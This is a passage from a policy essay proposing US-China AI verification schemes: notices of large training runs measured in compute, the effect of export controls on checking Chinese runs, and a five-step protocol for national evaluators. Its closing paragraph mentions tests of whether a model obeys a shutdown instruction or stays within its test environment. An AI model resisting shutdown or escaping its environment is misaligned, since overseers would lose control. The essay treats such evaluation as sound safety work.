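**Notices of very large training runs** would directly concern the pace of AI development. A developer would tell its own government before starting a run above an agreed size. That government would give the other government the start date and the amount of compute, but not the company's name or methods. The other government would compare the notice with its satellite images and other intelligence. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) supports starting with compute, because even developers find many properties of their own models hard to verify.

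The two countries would have trouble agreeing on a compute threshold for disclosure. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about a third of the 10^25 FLOP at which European law requires notice, and about a thirtieth of 10^26. Chinese runs have probably grown since, but a high threshold would still apply mostly to American developers, which have more chips. A low threshold would include many more runs and be harder to check. Both governments would also want to exempt military work, and a developer could then hide a commercial run by calling it military.

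American export controls may slow Chinese developers down, but they also make Chinese training runs harder to check. When a Chinese company rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia, the data centre has records that Washington might obtain. If the controls push that company onto Chinese chips at home, Washington has to rely on satellites and spies.

China would also expect something in return. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes international institutions that would attract members by offering access to advanced chips. Chip access is probably the most valuable thing Washington could offer, but Amodei's plan rules it out. A smaller trade might be possible, such as a fixed number of chips for data centres that both sides could monitor. Any such trade would need Trump's approval, and before the September summit he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it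 is".

**National evaluators** would each test their own country's models. In the United States this could be the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and China could nominate one of its own institutes. They might proceed as follows:

1. Both evaluators agree on a test, a danger threshold, and the time and compute a model may use.
2. Each runs the test on the same open-weight model, and they compare scores.
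3. If the scores differ, they correct the set-up until the results match.
4. Each tests the unreleased models of its own developers.
5. They tell each other only whether any model has passed the threshold.

The second step uses China's open-weight releases. If the Americans scored the same open model at 60% and the Chinese scored it at 45%, they would discover that their results disagreed before either side had revealed anything about a secret model. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tried a joint test of this kind on Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024.

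A single test result would show whether a country had reached a dangerous capability, but not how fast it was advancing. Repeated tests against a series of thresholds would show more about its pace, but also how close the race was. The evaluators could therefore start with one threshold and make the result trigger a safeguard, such as a delay before release. Gilad Abiri makes the related suggestion in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the US-China AI dialogue should next address what developers must do before they release a system.

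The scheme depends on each government's honesty, because an evaluator could test an older model or withhold a bad result. A good test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon also contains information about building one, which neither country would want to give the other. The evaluators could begin with published tests of whether a model obeys a shutdown instruction or stays within its test environment. They could run these on open-weight models without sharing anything either country now keeps secret.
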